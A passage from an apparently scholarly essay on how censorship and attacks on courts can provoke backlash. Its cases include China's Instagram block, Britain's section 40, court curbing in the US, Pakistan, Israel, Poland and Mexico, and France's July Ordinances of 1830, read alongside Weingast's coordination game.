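The new VPN users then went to other blocked sites. Twitter sign-ups from the mainland rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. The newcomers weren't dissidents, and almost 80% of the accounts they followed first belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. Only 1% of their first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3% for established users, but by the second day they were mentioning it about as often as everyone else. Blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia had about 160,000 more views on September 29 than in the week before.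 Views rose for pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, among others, which experienced VPN users had presumably read long ago. There had been little political talk on Chinese Instagram itself, according to an interview published by the Open Technology Fund.

The timing of the 2014 rise in Twitter use on the mainland points to the block as the cause, rather than demand for news of the protests. Use rose little in the first days of the protests, then climbed when the block began. It didn't jump in Hong Kong, where interest in the protests should have been strongest. A crisis can, however, lead people to evade censorship on its own. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that the pandemic led people to get around the firewall and to encounter sensitive material that had nothing to do with the virus.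 The numbers for 2014 are less certain than the timing, because people who share their location are not typical users and the Wikipedia figures include readers outside China.

Some of the effect lasted. Among the Twitter users who discussed the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo when he died in July 2017, Hobbs and Roberts found about three times as many as expected who had joined in the week after the Instagram block. About six times the usual number of people had signed up at that time, so each of them was about half as likely as an ordinary new user to end up discussing Liu.

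The Chinese government then made VPNs harder to use. Complaints about failing connections began in November 2014, and by January 2015 the government had reportedly upgraded the firewall. Hobbs and Roberts can't show that the Instagram users were the reason. Officials did not retreat, and nobody organized to make them. Most of the reaction was quiet evasion rather than backlash in the sense used here, and tighter control followed within months.

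### The students who had free access

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether a lack of tools was all that kept university students in Beijing from foreign news. If it was, free tools should have had much the same effect as the Instagram block. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from a Stanford research center, the experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and randomly assigned 1,400 students to either a control group or free access to the uncensored internet. Some of the students with access were also encouraged to read foreign news.

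A Chinese blog post, *媒體審查真的有助於威權統治嗎* (2021) ("Does media censorship really help authoritarian rule?"), quotes Chen and Yang's finding that students who received only access to a tool for getting around the firewall spent "virtually no time" on foreign news sites throughout the experiment. Students who also received encouragement were 14 percentage points, or 25%, more likely to activate the tool. These figures imply that somewhat over half of the students with access alone activated it, so many of them could get around the firewall but hardly used the tool for news.

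The encouragement consisted of newsletters and small payments. According to a digest of the paper by Lantern, which makes a tool for getting around censorship, the payments were $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The payments stopped after four months, but the students who had received them still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on foreign news sites than the students who had been given only access. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month of their own money to keep their access.

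Three or four minutes a week was enough to change many of the students' views. The American Economic Association reports in its summary that they trusted the government less, were more pessimistic about the economy and more often intended to leave the country. They shared little of what they had learned with other people. Chen and Yang built a simple model that included the low demand for uncensored information and how little students shared, and concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens received uncensored access.

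The two studies are compatible. Instagram's users wanted back something they had used every day, whereas the students had never been in the habit of reading foreign newspapers and so did not miss what the firewall blocked. Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects only when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and they run little risk of punishment for evading the block. Restrictions were also sudden in France in July 1830, when a royal ordinance against the press helped bring down the king within days.

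### Censorship that nobody notices

A careful censor can avoid most of this attention. Roberts's dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), sorts online censorship into three methods. Fear deters people with the threat of punishment. Friction makes material slower, more expensive or more awkward to reach, without banning it outright. Flooding buries it under other material. Fear only works if people know about the threat, and from the threat they can tell that there is something worth hiding. Friction and flooding don't have this drawback. A reader whose page fails to load may blame the connection and open another site, and a reader who finds many positive articles on a topic may never look for the missing one.

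Roberts argues that most people will put up with very little delay or expense to read political news, so a small increase in either stops most of them, particularly if they don't realize that a censor caused it. The few who persist are mostly those already interested in politics. The Chinese government treated Google in roughly this way, slowing it for several years after a dispute in 2010 and blocking it outright only in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts suspect that this weaned users off Google without giving them a reason to look for a VPN on any particular day.

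Unnoticed censorship also distorts what we know about censorship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials suppress 1,000 articles, the public hears about 50 of these cases, and 20 of the articles end up with more readers than they would otherwise have had. The true rate of backfiring is 2%, but someone who collects cases from the news will conclude that it is 40%, and someone who collects only the famous cases will think suppression always backfires. Nobody has good real figures, as *Exploring the Streisand Effect* acknowledges, because the most successful censorship leaves no record to count.

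Jansen and Martin see this as the main flaw in writing about the Streisand effect, and they look for cases in which censorship worked for a long time before it came to light. Soviet censors cut passages from the "complete" works of Lenin and kept the cuts secret until the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1996 the journalist Nicky Hager published a book about Echelon, a surveillance system run by the United States and four allies, but few people who weren't already worried about government spying noticed until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Jansen and Martin compare such secrets to an onion. A few people at the center know everything, people in each layer further out know less, and most of the public knows nothing.

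They attribute the difference between these cases and the famous failures to what censors do to reduce outrage. Censors can cover up what they have done. They can devalue the target, as American officials did when they treated reporters who asked about CIA plots against Fidel Castro as a lunatic fringe, until a Senate committee confirmed in 1975 that the CIA had plotted with the mafia to kill him. They can reinterpret events by lying, playing down the harm, blaming others or choosing kinder words. In 2012 a Scottish council banned a nine-year-old, Martha Payne, from photographing her school lunches for her blog, saying the pictures made the kitchen staff fear for their jobs. Censors can also send complaints through official channels that look fair but lead nowhere. And they can intimidate people or buy their silence, for example with a legal settlement that forbids anyone to discuss it.

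Opponents can answer each tactic by exposing the censorship, defending the person it targets, describing it as an injustice, appealing to the public instead of waiting for an official body, and refusing to give in to threats or bribes. In 2009 the trading company Trafigura obtained a court order that stopped the *Guardian* from reporting a question in Parliament about toxic waste, and even from mentioning the order. The *Guardian* announced that it couldn't report something a member of Parliament had said. Twitter users worked out the missing details overnight, and Trafigura gave up by midday. The Scottish council reversed its ban almost as fast after national newspapers covered it.

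Jansen and Martin's account fits the Sedition Act quite well. The Federalists could use official channels and intimidation, but they held their trials in open court, in a country full of opposition newspapers, so a cover-up was impossible. The account is less useful for prediction. Jansen and Martin treat a backfire as what happens when the tactics fail, so whenever censorship backfires, one can always say afterward that the censor used the tactics badly. They do make one definite claim, that backfire usually depends on media coverage.

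### The British press and section 40

Newspapers supply much of that coverage, which gives them an advantage over other firms when a government tries to oversee them. In July 2011 the British public learned that the *News of the World* had intercepted voicemail messages left for Milly Dowler, a missing schoolgirl who was later found murdered. Prime Minister David Cameron set up an inquiry under a senior judge, Brian Leveson, who reported in November 2012. Leveson proposed that newspapers keep regulating themselves, but through a body independent of editors and owners. A separate body would check whether this regulator met certain standards, and the law would give publishers a reason to join it.

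Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 was meant to give publishers a reason to join an approved regulator. In English courts the loser of a civil case usually pays most of the winner's legal costs. Under section 40, a publisher outside an approved regulator would normally have had to pay both sides' costs in a libel or privacy case, even if it won. If each side spent £200,000 and the newspaper won, it would recover most of its £200,000 under the usual rule but bear the full £400,000 under section 40. A publisher that had joined would not normally have had to pay the other side's costs even if it lost, because the claimant could have used the regulator's cheap arbitration scheme instead. Judges could depart from either rule where applying it would be unjust.

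All three main parties supported the scheme in Parliament, but section 40 could take effect only if a minister signed an order, and no minister ever did. Most of the large newspaper groups set up their own regulator in 2014, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), and refused to seek approval for it. The only regulator that gained approval, Impress, attracted mainly small publishers. Much of its money came from a family charity of Max Mosley, a former head of world motor racing who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*, and the newspapers publicized this connection.

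The press argued that papers wouldn't be free to choose whether to join an approved regulator if staying out meant paying an opponent's legal costs even after winning. Editors said section 40 would punish papers even for stories they had proved true in court. They argued that a rich man with something to hide could threaten to sue at little risk to himself, and a local newspaper that couldn't afford a single such case would drop the story. They also objected to approval by a body created by royal charter, because politicians could amend the charter, although only with a two-thirds majority in each house of Parliament.

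The victims of press intrusion, many of whom worked with the campaign group Hacked Off, replied that only the rich could then afford to sue a newspaper. Any publisher could avoid the penalty by joining an approved regulator and offering arbitration. They pointed out that Leveson's was the seventh official inquiry into the press in less than seventy years, and that newspapers had promised to reform themselves after earlier inquiries. Cameron had also assured the victims that he would act on the report. The public was hearing about section 40 mostly from the companies that would have to pay under it.

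I find the press's objection to the costs penalty stronger than its objection to the charter.

A two-thirds majority is hard to get, whereas a newspaper that won a case would have faced the penalty immediately. But the victims were also right about who could afford to sue, and the repeal of section 40 did nothing to fix that problem.

The government held a public consultation that ended in January 2017. Newspapers urged their readers to take part, and most of the people who responded directly wanted section 40 repealed, a result that reflects the newspapers' reach more than public opinion. The Conservatives promised repeal in their 2017 manifesto. In March 2018 the culture secretary, Matt Hancock, confirmed that the government would not bring the section into force, and Parliament repealed it in the Media Act 2024.

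Section 40 meets the first three premises, even though the loss was only a threat. For eleven years a single signature could have brought it into force, so publishers had reason to keep fighting. The fourth premise is doubtful. The press did not end up with less oversight than it had in 2011, since IPSO can fine its members, unlike the body it replaced. No national daily newspaper joined an approved regulator while section 40 was on the statute book. A milder incentive might have persuaded some of the large publishers to join one, but there is no way to check.

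## Attacks on courts and the public that defends them

Court curbing is action by a government to reduce the powers, independence or membership of courts. Crowds of people with no case before any judge have defeated some governments that tried it, even though courts should be easy targets. Courts rely on other officials to carry out their rulings, and judges mostly can't publish their side of a dispute with the government, the way British newspapers did over section 40, because a judge who campaigns in public looks like a politician.

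Such people may still want a strong court because they might need one later, for example if police arrest them without cause. Supporters of opposition parties have a more immediate reason, since a court may be the only body able to stop the government. Konrad Adenauer, later West Germany's first chancellor, told the convention that wrote its constitution that a parliamentary majority could be a dictatorship too, and that he wanted a constitutional court as protection. The political scientist Georg Vanberg quotes him in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*.

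By Olson's reasoning, few people would go to any trouble for a benefit this widely shared. But someone who is already voting can punish a government with almost no extra effort.

### Vanberg's model

Courts that review laws have few means of enforcing their decisions. In *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency*, Vanberg (2009) argues that a government still respects a court when voters value the court and can see when the government defies it. If either condition fails, the government can ignore a ruling without losing much.

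In a hypothetical case, ignoring a ruling lets a government keep a policy worth 4 percentage points of the vote at the next election. Its expected loss is the share of voters who would desert it if they found out it had ignored the ruling, multiplied by the chance that they find out.

| | Would desert the government | Chance they find out | Expected loss | Government's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
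| Popular court, open defiance | 10 points | 90% | 9 points | Obey |
| Popular court, quiet evasion | 10 points | 30% | 3 points | Evade |
| Unpopular court, open defiance | 3 points | 90% | 2.7 points | Defy |

A government benefits from evading the popular court only if the chance of discovery is below 40%, but it benefits from defying the unpopular one even if everyone finds out. The same comparison applies when a government wants to remove judges rather than ignore them.

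Judges who expect the government to defy a ruling may prefer to uphold a law they think unconstitutional, because open defiance would expose the court's weakness. Vanberg studied Germany's Federal Constitutional Court using statistics on its decisions, case studies, and interviews with judges and legislators. He concluded that the interests of governing majorities, public opinion and the transparency of politics all strongly influence what judges decide. A long period without conflict between a court and a government can therefore mean either that the court is strong or that its judges avoid confrontation.

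*Efficacious judging on apex courts* describes strong versions of this reasoning in which nobody ever attacks a court, because the judges foresee every attack and avoid provoking it. In practice, as Schroeder (2018) points out, governments often confront even courts that the public supports. They may misjudge the public or think the policy is worth the backlash.

### Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court

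In 1935 and 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down central parts of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's program against the Depression. No seat on the Court had opened during his first term. In November 1936 he won 46 of the 48 states, and on February 5, 1937, he asked Congress to let him appoint an extra justice for each one over 70 who didn't retire, up to six. Six of the nine justices were over 70, so he could have enlarged the Court to fifteen at once.

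Roosevelt first claimed that elderly judges couldn't keep up with their work. Few people believed him, and he soon argued openly that the Court was obstructing the country's recovery. In March Senator Burton Wheeler read out a letter from Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes saying that the Court was fully up to date with its work.

Wheeler, a Democrat like Roosevelt, had supported much of the New Deal. Democrats held more than three quarters of the Senate, and Republican leaders kept quiet so that the fight would stay inside the president's party. In May the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 10–8 against the bill, with seven Democrats among the ten. The full Senate sent it back to committee by 70 votes to 20 on July 22, which killed it.

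Gallup asked Americans about the plan eighteen times between February and June. The country was closely divided at first, and support fell later in the spring. The political scientist Gregory Caldeira, who analyzed these polls in 1987, found that press coverage and the justices' own behavior strongly influenced opinion. On March 29 the Court upheld a state minimum wage for women by 5–4. Justice Owen Roberts voted with the majority, less than a year after he had voted to strike down a similar law. On April 12 the Court upheld the federal law protecting labor unions. Justice Willis Van Devanter, a firm opponent of the New Deal, announced his retirement on the day of the committee vote. A law passed in March let him retire on full pay.

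Justice Roberts apparently voted in the minimum-wage case in December 1936, weeks before anyone outside Roosevelt's circle knew of the court-packing plan. The decision came out later because another justice was ill. The plan therefore could not have influenced his vote, though Roosevelt's landslide could have. This timing doesn't fit the usual account, which Driscoll and Nelson repeat in *The Costs of Court Curbing*, that the Court upheld New Deal programs only after Roosevelt's threat. The plan may still have influenced the justices in the cases they decided that spring.

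Roosevelt's bill failed, but he achieved its purpose. The Court upheld Social Security in May 1937, and he had appointed seven new justices by the end of 1941. The Court did not strike down another federal law for exceeding Congress's power over interstate commerce until 1995. The Court's defenders kept it at nine justices, where it remains, but it stopped resisting the policies that had led Roosevelt to attack it. That concession may even have helped defeat the bill, since many voters no longer had a reason to want more justices.

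Nelson and Driscoll distinguish court packing, which Roosevelt proposed, from court curbing. A president who packs a court wants it to remain powerful, because he expects to like its rulings. By that standard, Roosevelt got almost everything he wanted from the 1937 fight, but it left a lasting split among Democrats.

### What curbing a court costs a politician

Voters may have to abandon their own party to defend a court at the polls. In two survey experiments published in 2023, Driscoll and Nelson tested how many Americans would do so.

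In August 2021 the polling firm YouGov showed 2,000 people a short description of a US senator. Depending on the version, the senator supported a plan to stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases on issues such as abortion and school prayer, opposed the plan, or issued a statement honoring the Court. Some versions gave the senator's party and others didn't. Driscoll and Nelson combined the answers into a score for support of the senator, from 0 (no support) to 1.

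When the description gave no party, senators who backed the plan scored 0.14 lower than those who opposed it and 0.19 lower than those who issued the statement. These are moderately large effects, about half a standard deviation. But a senator who backed the plan still scored 0.42 among members of his own party, compared with 0.19 among members of the other party.

Respondents also divided an imaginary $1,000 among the senator, his challenger and a candidate in some other race. If they didn't know the senator's party, backing the plan cost him $132 compared with opposing it, and the challenger gained about the same amount. If he belonged to their own party, he lost $104, but only $29 of that went to the challenger. Even the third of respondents with the highest regard for the Court sent most of the money they withdrew from their own party's senator to another race, to show disapproval without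 helping the other party win.

The earlier experiment, in November 2019, gave voters more factors to weigh. Each of 1,000 people recruited online saw 15 pairs of invented candidates and chose one from each pair. The candidates differed on court curbing, guns, tariffs, college tuition and discrimination against LGBT people. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, support for curbing the Court lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 4 percentage points. Support for background checks on gun buyers, or for protecting LGBT people from discrimination, raised it by 13 to 15 points, and belonging to the respondent's party raised it by about 25. Nearly all of the drop for court curbing came from the third of respondents who thought most highly of the Court. The drop was 15 points among them and indistinguishable from zero among the rest.

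A 4-point penalty would decide a close race, but most races aren't close. Driscoll and Nelson note that half the winners of open congressional seats take more than 60% of the vote. They also think survey experiments may exaggerate effects, because respondents read about the Court immediately before answering. On the other hand, nobody in the experiments had watched months of marches and strikes, which can change minds and put pressure on politicians beyond the threat of lost votes. The results are therefore better evidence of how voters react to an obscure bill than of how they react to a national crisis.

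Engst and Gschwend found wider opposition to court curbing in an experiment in eight European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Even supporters of the current government tended to reject reforms that would have shifted power from judges to the government. Respondents chose between reforms rather than candidates, so they could reject a reform without abandoning their party.

### Pakistan, 2007 to 2009

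General Pervez Musharraf had taken power in a 1999 coup and had less to fear from voters than an elected president would. On March 9, 2007, he suspended Pakistan's chief justice, Iftikhar Chaudhry, for alleged misconduct. Chaudhry had blocked the sale of the state steel company and demanded to know what had happened to people the security services were believed to be holding. He also seemed likely to obstruct Musharraf's plan to win another term as president while remaining head of the army.

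Lawyers boycotted the courts and marched in their black suits. Private television channels, which Musharraf's government had begun to license in 2002, showed police manhandling Chaudhry and then broadcast his slow processions between cities, along roads lined with crowds. Violence during his visit to Karachi on May 12 killed about forty people. The Supreme Court reinstated Chaudhry on July 20.

The Court was considering whether Musharraf's reelection in October had been lawful. On November 3, before it could rule, he declared a state of emergency, suspended the constitution and required judges to take a new oath. About sixty judges refused or were not invited to take it, and lost their posts. He put Chaudhry under house arrest, jailed thousands of lawyers and activists, and had cable companies stop carrying private news channels.

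In Vanberg's model, Musharraf was trying to make his attack on the courts harder to see. But most Pakistanis who followed the news already knew about Chaudhry, and everyone else could tell from the blackout that something serious had happened. Some channels continued by satellite and over the internet. Like the block on Instagram in China, the blackout took away something that people used every day.

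Musharraf lifted the emergency in December, and his allies lost the parliamentary election in February 2008. Voters were also angry about food prices, power cuts and the assassination of the opposition leader Benazir Bhutto, so the dispute over the judges was not the only reason for the result. Musharraf resigned in August to avoid impeachment. His successor, Bhutto's widower Asif Ali Zardari, then delayed Chaudhry's return, apparently because he feared Chaudhry would revive old corruption cases. Zardari's government agreed to reinstate Chaudhry only on March 16, 2009, when lawyers and the opposition leader Nawaz Sharif were leading a march on the capital.

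Pakistan fits the fourth premise of the backlash argument well. In July 2009 the restored Court declared Musharraf's emergency illegal, and in 2012 it removed a prime minister from office. The government ended up with less control over the judges than it had before it suspended Chaudhry. But the decisive pressure came from street protests, which depended on lawyers and rival parties acting together, and the threat of losing votes played only a small part.

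### Israel since January 2023

Israel has no single written constitution and only one house of parliament, the Knesset, which the governing coalition normally controls. The Supreme Court is therefore one of the few checks on the government. On January 4, 2023, a week after Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's new government took office, Justice Minister Yariv Levin announced a plan to weaken the Court. The Times of Israel's *Coalition scored successes in judicial overhaul, but High Court, elections, will decide* describes the most far-reaching part as a bill that would have let the Knesset override the Court's decisions.

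Hundreds of thousands of people protested, workers went on strike, and military reservists, including fighter pilots, threatened not to report for duty. Netanyahu shelved the override bill in March. In July his coalition did pass an amendment that stopped judges from striking down government decisions as extremely unreasonable. The Court annulled it on January 1, 2024, by 8 votes to 7, according to TRT World's *Top Israeli court overturns key component of Netanyahu's judicial overhaul*. The justices also held by 12–3 that they could overturn Basic Laws, the statutes that serve as Israel's constitution. The government's first success thus led the Court to use this power for the first time in Israel's 75-year history.

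By then the protests had stopped. Hamas had attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and the country was at war. Levin revived his program in early 2025, and in March the Knesset changed how Israel selects judges. Rosenberg (2026) explains in *Knesset moves to dismantle Netanyahu government’s judicial reforms* that a nine-member committee appoints judges. A Supreme Court appointment used to need seven votes, so the committee's three justices could block one by voting together. The new law required only five votes, including one each from the coalition and the opposition, and replaced the bar association's two members with lawyers chosen by politicians.

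JNS's *Israeli High Court hears petitions against law reshaping judicial selection committee* reports that opponents of the law told the Supreme Court that politicians would choose judges for their loyalty. The government's lawyers answered that judges had too much influence over who joined them, and that elected officials deserved a larger say because the Court could overturn laws. The government's complaint about the old system was reasonable. But after a year of deadlock, the law lets each political camp take a turn picking a justice without the other's consent, which seems likely to fill the Court with partisans.

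Levin could also restrict the courts without any new law. According to Israel National News' *Supreme Court Order*, he refused for about a year and a half to convene the judicial selection committee, until the Court ordered him to publish a list of candidates for district judgeships. By the end of the government's term, more than 50 judicial posts were vacant. Leaving posts unfilled attracts less attention than a bill to override the Supreme Court, so this tactic resembles quiet evasion in Vanberg's model.

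In July 2026 the coalition passed a law letting ministers disregard the attorney general's legal opinions, which otherwise bind the government unless a court rules differently. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but the Greek news site Enikos (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has suspended it.

Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority in the election of October 27, 2026. His bloc won 53 of the 120 seats, the opposition bloc led by the former military chief Gadi Eisenkot won 48, and mostly Arab parties won 19, according to JNS's *Right-wing bloc wins Israeli election with 53 seats, Likud takes top spot*. The new Knesset began to repeal the changes before anyone had formed a government. It passed three repeal bills on first reading overnight on November 30, according to Xinhua's *Israeli lawmakers move to roll back Netanyahu's judicial overhaul* (2026). The two bills on selecting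 judges each got 60 votes in favor, and the bill on the attorney general passed 53–35. All three still needed two more readings.

The repeal may never become law. Eisenkot's majority depends on Arab parties that some of his allies refuse to govern with. He had until December 6 to form a government, with a possible 14-day extension. If he fails, the president could ask Netanyahu to try next, as The Jewish Press' *Knesset begins reversing Netanyahu government’s judicial and media reforms* (2026) explains. The election also did not show that voters had punished Netanyahu for curbing the courts. His bloc was still the largest, and Khaleej Times' *Israel parliament passes key step to overturn Netanyahu's judicial reform* (2026) attributes the opposition's control of parliament partly to record turnout by Arab citizens angry at his government.

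Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar, who defended the 2025 law, warned of a backlash if the Knesset repealed such moderate changes, saying "much more radical proposals will follow".

### Poland and Mexico

In Poland, the Law and Justice party won the October 2015 election and quickly took control of the Constitutional Tribunal. It elected five judges, although the previous parliament had already filled those seats, three of them lawfully. In March 2016 the Tribunal struck down a law that would have hampered its work, and the government refused to publish the ruling. Large crowds protested. After more protests in July 2017, President Andrzej Duda vetoed two bills that would have given politicians control over the Supreme Court and the council that nominates judges. He signed revised versions that December, and Law and Justice won another majority in the lower house in 2019.

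Poles could see all this happening at first, but too few of the government's own voters valued the Tribunal enough to leave a party that was also paying them generous new child benefits. Government lawbreaking became harder to see once the party had appointed most of the Tribunal's judges. People can learn from an independent court's ruling that the government has broken the law, but they learn little from a ruling by the government's own appointees. *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (Driscoll 2025) reports survey experiments in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland that support this. Courts that the public saw as independent could make lawbreaking politically damaging for an executive, while weak courts could not.

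Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but the judges it had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal stayed. When the new government tried to reform the judicial council in 2024, President Duda sent the bill to that Tribunal.

Mexico's government went further and faced less resistance from the public. In February 2024 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, whose plans the Supreme Court had repeatedly blocked, proposed that voters elect all federal judges, including the justices. His party's candidate, Claudia Sheinbaum, won the presidency in June with about 60% of the vote, and the governing coalition won two thirds of the lower house. Judges and court employees went on strike, and protesters broke into the Senate, but senators passed the amendment on September 11 by 86 votes to 41. In November, seven of the eleven justices were willing to strike down parts of it, one fewer than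 they needed.

Mexicans who followed politics knew about the amendment, so the condition that failed was public regard for the court. Many Mexicans thought judges were corrupt or served the rich, and polls showed large majorities for electing them, although the governing party had commissioned some of those polls. Supporters could argue that the amendment gave power to voters, not to the president. The government also benefited because the next congressional election was almost three years away. Only about 13% of voters took part in Mexico's first judicial elections in June 2025.

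## How separate opponents come to act together

Olson's theory explains how ten firms with the same grievance organize, but not how they come to act with people who have a different grievance, or hardly any, as lawyers and rival parties did in Pakistan from 2007. The second premise of the backlash argument requires the people who lose from a measure to gain allies as well as organize.

### Weingast's game

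In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Barry Weingast treats the defense of rights as a coordination problem. He models it as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can take wealth from both groups, from one or from neither. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. A group gives something up by resisting, and resistance works only if both groups take part.

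The economists Cason and Mui adapted the game for experiments in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012). In their version, the ruler takes 6 points from each group he wrongs, but half are wasted and he gets only 3. If he wrongs only one group, he gives 1 of his 3 points to the other group to keep it on his side. Resisting costs a group 1 point. Each cell of the table gives the payoffs to the ruler, group A and group B, in that order.

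| Ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongs nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Wrongs A and pays B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Wrongs both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the ruler wrongs A and pays B. A would resist if B joined in, since A would then get 7 points instead of 2. But B gets 9 by staying out and at most 8 by resisting, so B stays out whatever A does. A expects this, so A doesn't resist either. The ruler ends up with 8 points, compared with 6 if he had left everyone alone.

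If the ruler wrongs both groups, each does best by doing what the other does. Both may still submit, because a group that resists alone gets only 1 point. But compared with submitting, a group that resists gains 5 points if the other joins it and loses 1 if the other doesn't, so resisting has the higher expected payoff if the group thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will join.

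Weingast thought that groups who face the same ruler repeatedly might learn to defend each other. If B is as likely as A to be the next victim, then without mutual defense B gets 9 in half the later rounds and 2 in the other half, an average of 5.5. With mutual defense, the ruler leaves everyone alone and B gets 8. That gain soon makes up for the 2 points B gives up by helping A now. But if B is sure to remain the favorite, it gets 9 every time and has no selfish reason to help. A ruler therefore benefits from targeting the same group each time.

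The two groups may also disagree about what counts as a wrong. B may think that A deserved what it got, or A may not know what B thinks. A constitution can help by stating in advance what a ruler may not do to anyone. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can punish wrongdoing together only if they share a standard for judging it, and that law can supply one if it is clear, stable, open and general. A ruler who publicly breaks such a rule can unite both groups, even if the act harms only one. Each group can see the breach and knows that the other can see it, and the favored group has a new reason to fear that it will be next.

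Cason and Mui had people play the game for money. When players met new partners every round and couldn't communicate, leaders wronged at least one of them 92.5% of the time. The rate was 87.9% when the same three people played together for an unpredictable number of rounds (eight on average) and 67.4% when they played together for fifty. Repetition didn't help more because leaders could use it too, and when a favored player resisted, they tended to make that player the next victim. When Cason and Mui hid from leaders which player had resisted, favored players became significantly more willing to resist.

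Communication helped more. In the games of unpredictable length, the rate of wrongdoing fell from 87.9% to 53.2% when the two players could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist. The favored player's announcement mattered most. The two players defeated the leader in 7 of 263 cases when only the victim promised to resist, and in 91 of 140 when both did. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) found that joint resistance succeeded in 58% of cases when players could write whatever they liked, compared with 15% when messages were more restricted. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) replaced each player with a small group and found the same rates of resistance and wrongdoing.

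The experiments add communication to Weingast's game, but other gaps remain. The game has no organizers who could bring the groups together, and each group acts as one person, so Olson's free riders don't exist. The ruler can't arrest anyone or cut the telephone lines. In an earlier experiment, leaders who could read the players' messages used them to choose their victims, which suggests that real governments would benefit from surveillance. The ruler also can't back down halfway, as most governments do. Finally, the game can show when opponents will combine, but it is no guide to whether a measure deserves opposition, because it treats every wrong as theft that leaves society poorer, and many oversight measures do more good than harm.

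### The July Ordinances

Charles X, king of France from 1824, got away with wronging one group at a time. In April 1827 he disbanded the Paris National Guard, a part-time militia of mostly shopkeepers and professional men. In June he reimposed censorship on the newspapers. Paris didn't rise up either time, though the liberal opposition won the elections that November. In 1829 Charles chose a hard-line royalist, Prince Jules de Polignac, to lead his government. The following March, 221 deputies voted to tell the king in a formal address that his ministers lacked the chamber's confidence. Charles dissolved the chamber, and in July voters elected an even more hostile one, with 274 opposition deputies to 143 supporters of the government.

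On July 25 he signed four ordinances, which the official newspaper published the next morning.

| Subject | What the ordinance did | Who lost most |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Required government permission, renewable every three months, for every newspaper and short pamphlet, and let the police seize the presses of anyone who printed without it | Journalists, newspaper owners, printers and their workers |
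| Chamber | Dissolved the new Chamber of Deputies before it had met | The deputies and the people who had voted for them |
| Franchise | Cut the number of deputies from 430 to 258, let the richest quarter of voters make the final choice, and stopped counting business taxes toward the amount of tax a man had to pay to vote | Merchants, manufacturers and other business owners |
| Elections | Called elections under the new rules for September | The whole opposition |

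Only about 94,000 Frenchmen could vote. Many businessmen qualified only because of the tax they paid on their trade. The third ordinance stopped counting that tax, so in effect it took the vote from them and left it with landowners.

Charles also broke a rule that all these groups recognized. The Charter of 1814, France's constitution, guaranteed a free press within the law and required the chamber's consent to new laws. Charles relied on Article 14, which let the king issue ordinances for the security of the state, but his opponents answered that one article couldn't authorize him to suspend the rest.

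Paris was calm on Monday, July 26, but the ordinances' opponents had begun to act. Forty-four journalists declared in a signed protest, written mainly by Adolphe Thiers of the newspaper *Le National*, that the government had abandoned the law and that obedience was no longer a duty. Government bonds fell on the stock exchange. Some manufacturers decided to close their workshops, and many printing shops closed because their customers' newspapers were now illegal.

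The fighting began on Tuesday, the first of the "three glorious days". Several newspapers printed the protest without permission, and Mangin sent police to seize their presses. At *Le Temps*, one of the managers, Jean-Jacques Baude, read aloud the penalties for burglary to the locksmith the police had brought, and the locksmith refused to touch the door. The police eventually got in with the help of the man who riveted irons onto convicts. Idle printing workers gathered in the streets with other Parisians, and soldiers under Marshal Marmont fired on the crowds. The liberal deputies met at the house of the banker Casimir Périer but couldn't agree to do anything.

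On Wednesday, people built barricades across the narrow streets of eastern Paris. Former National Guardsmen joined them with the muskets Charles had let them keep in 1827. Marmont sent columns of troops across the city, but they came under fire from windows and roofs, ran short of food and ammunition, and withdrew that night. The same day, the commercial court of Paris ordered a printer to honor his contract with a newspaper, ruling that an ordinance contrary to the Charter was not binding on anyone.

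Two infantry regiments changed sides on Thursday. Insurgents took the Louvre, and Marmont left the city. Charles agreed that night to withdraw the ordinances, but by then he had lost control of the capital. He abdicated on August 2, and a week later his cousin Louis-Philippe became king.

Journalists, deputies and business owners behaved much as Weingast's game predicts, but they did little of the fighting. The historian David Pinkney studied the records of the dead and wounded and found that most were skilled workers such as carpenters, masons, shoemakers and locksmiths. The ordinances took nothing from these workers, who had never been rich enough to vote, but the workers had other reasons to be angry. Poor harvests from 1827 had made bread expensive while a slump cut wages and jobs, and many workers disliked the Bourbon kings in any case. They had time to join in because employers had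 shut their workshops, and they took up the cause from the journalists.

Charles's poor preparation also helped his opponents. Part of his army was in Algiers, which it had captured three weeks earlier, and Marmont had too few men to hold Paris, a city of about 750,000. The same coalition might have failed against a better-prepared government. July 1830 is therefore stronger evidence that opponents with different motives can combine than that they will win.

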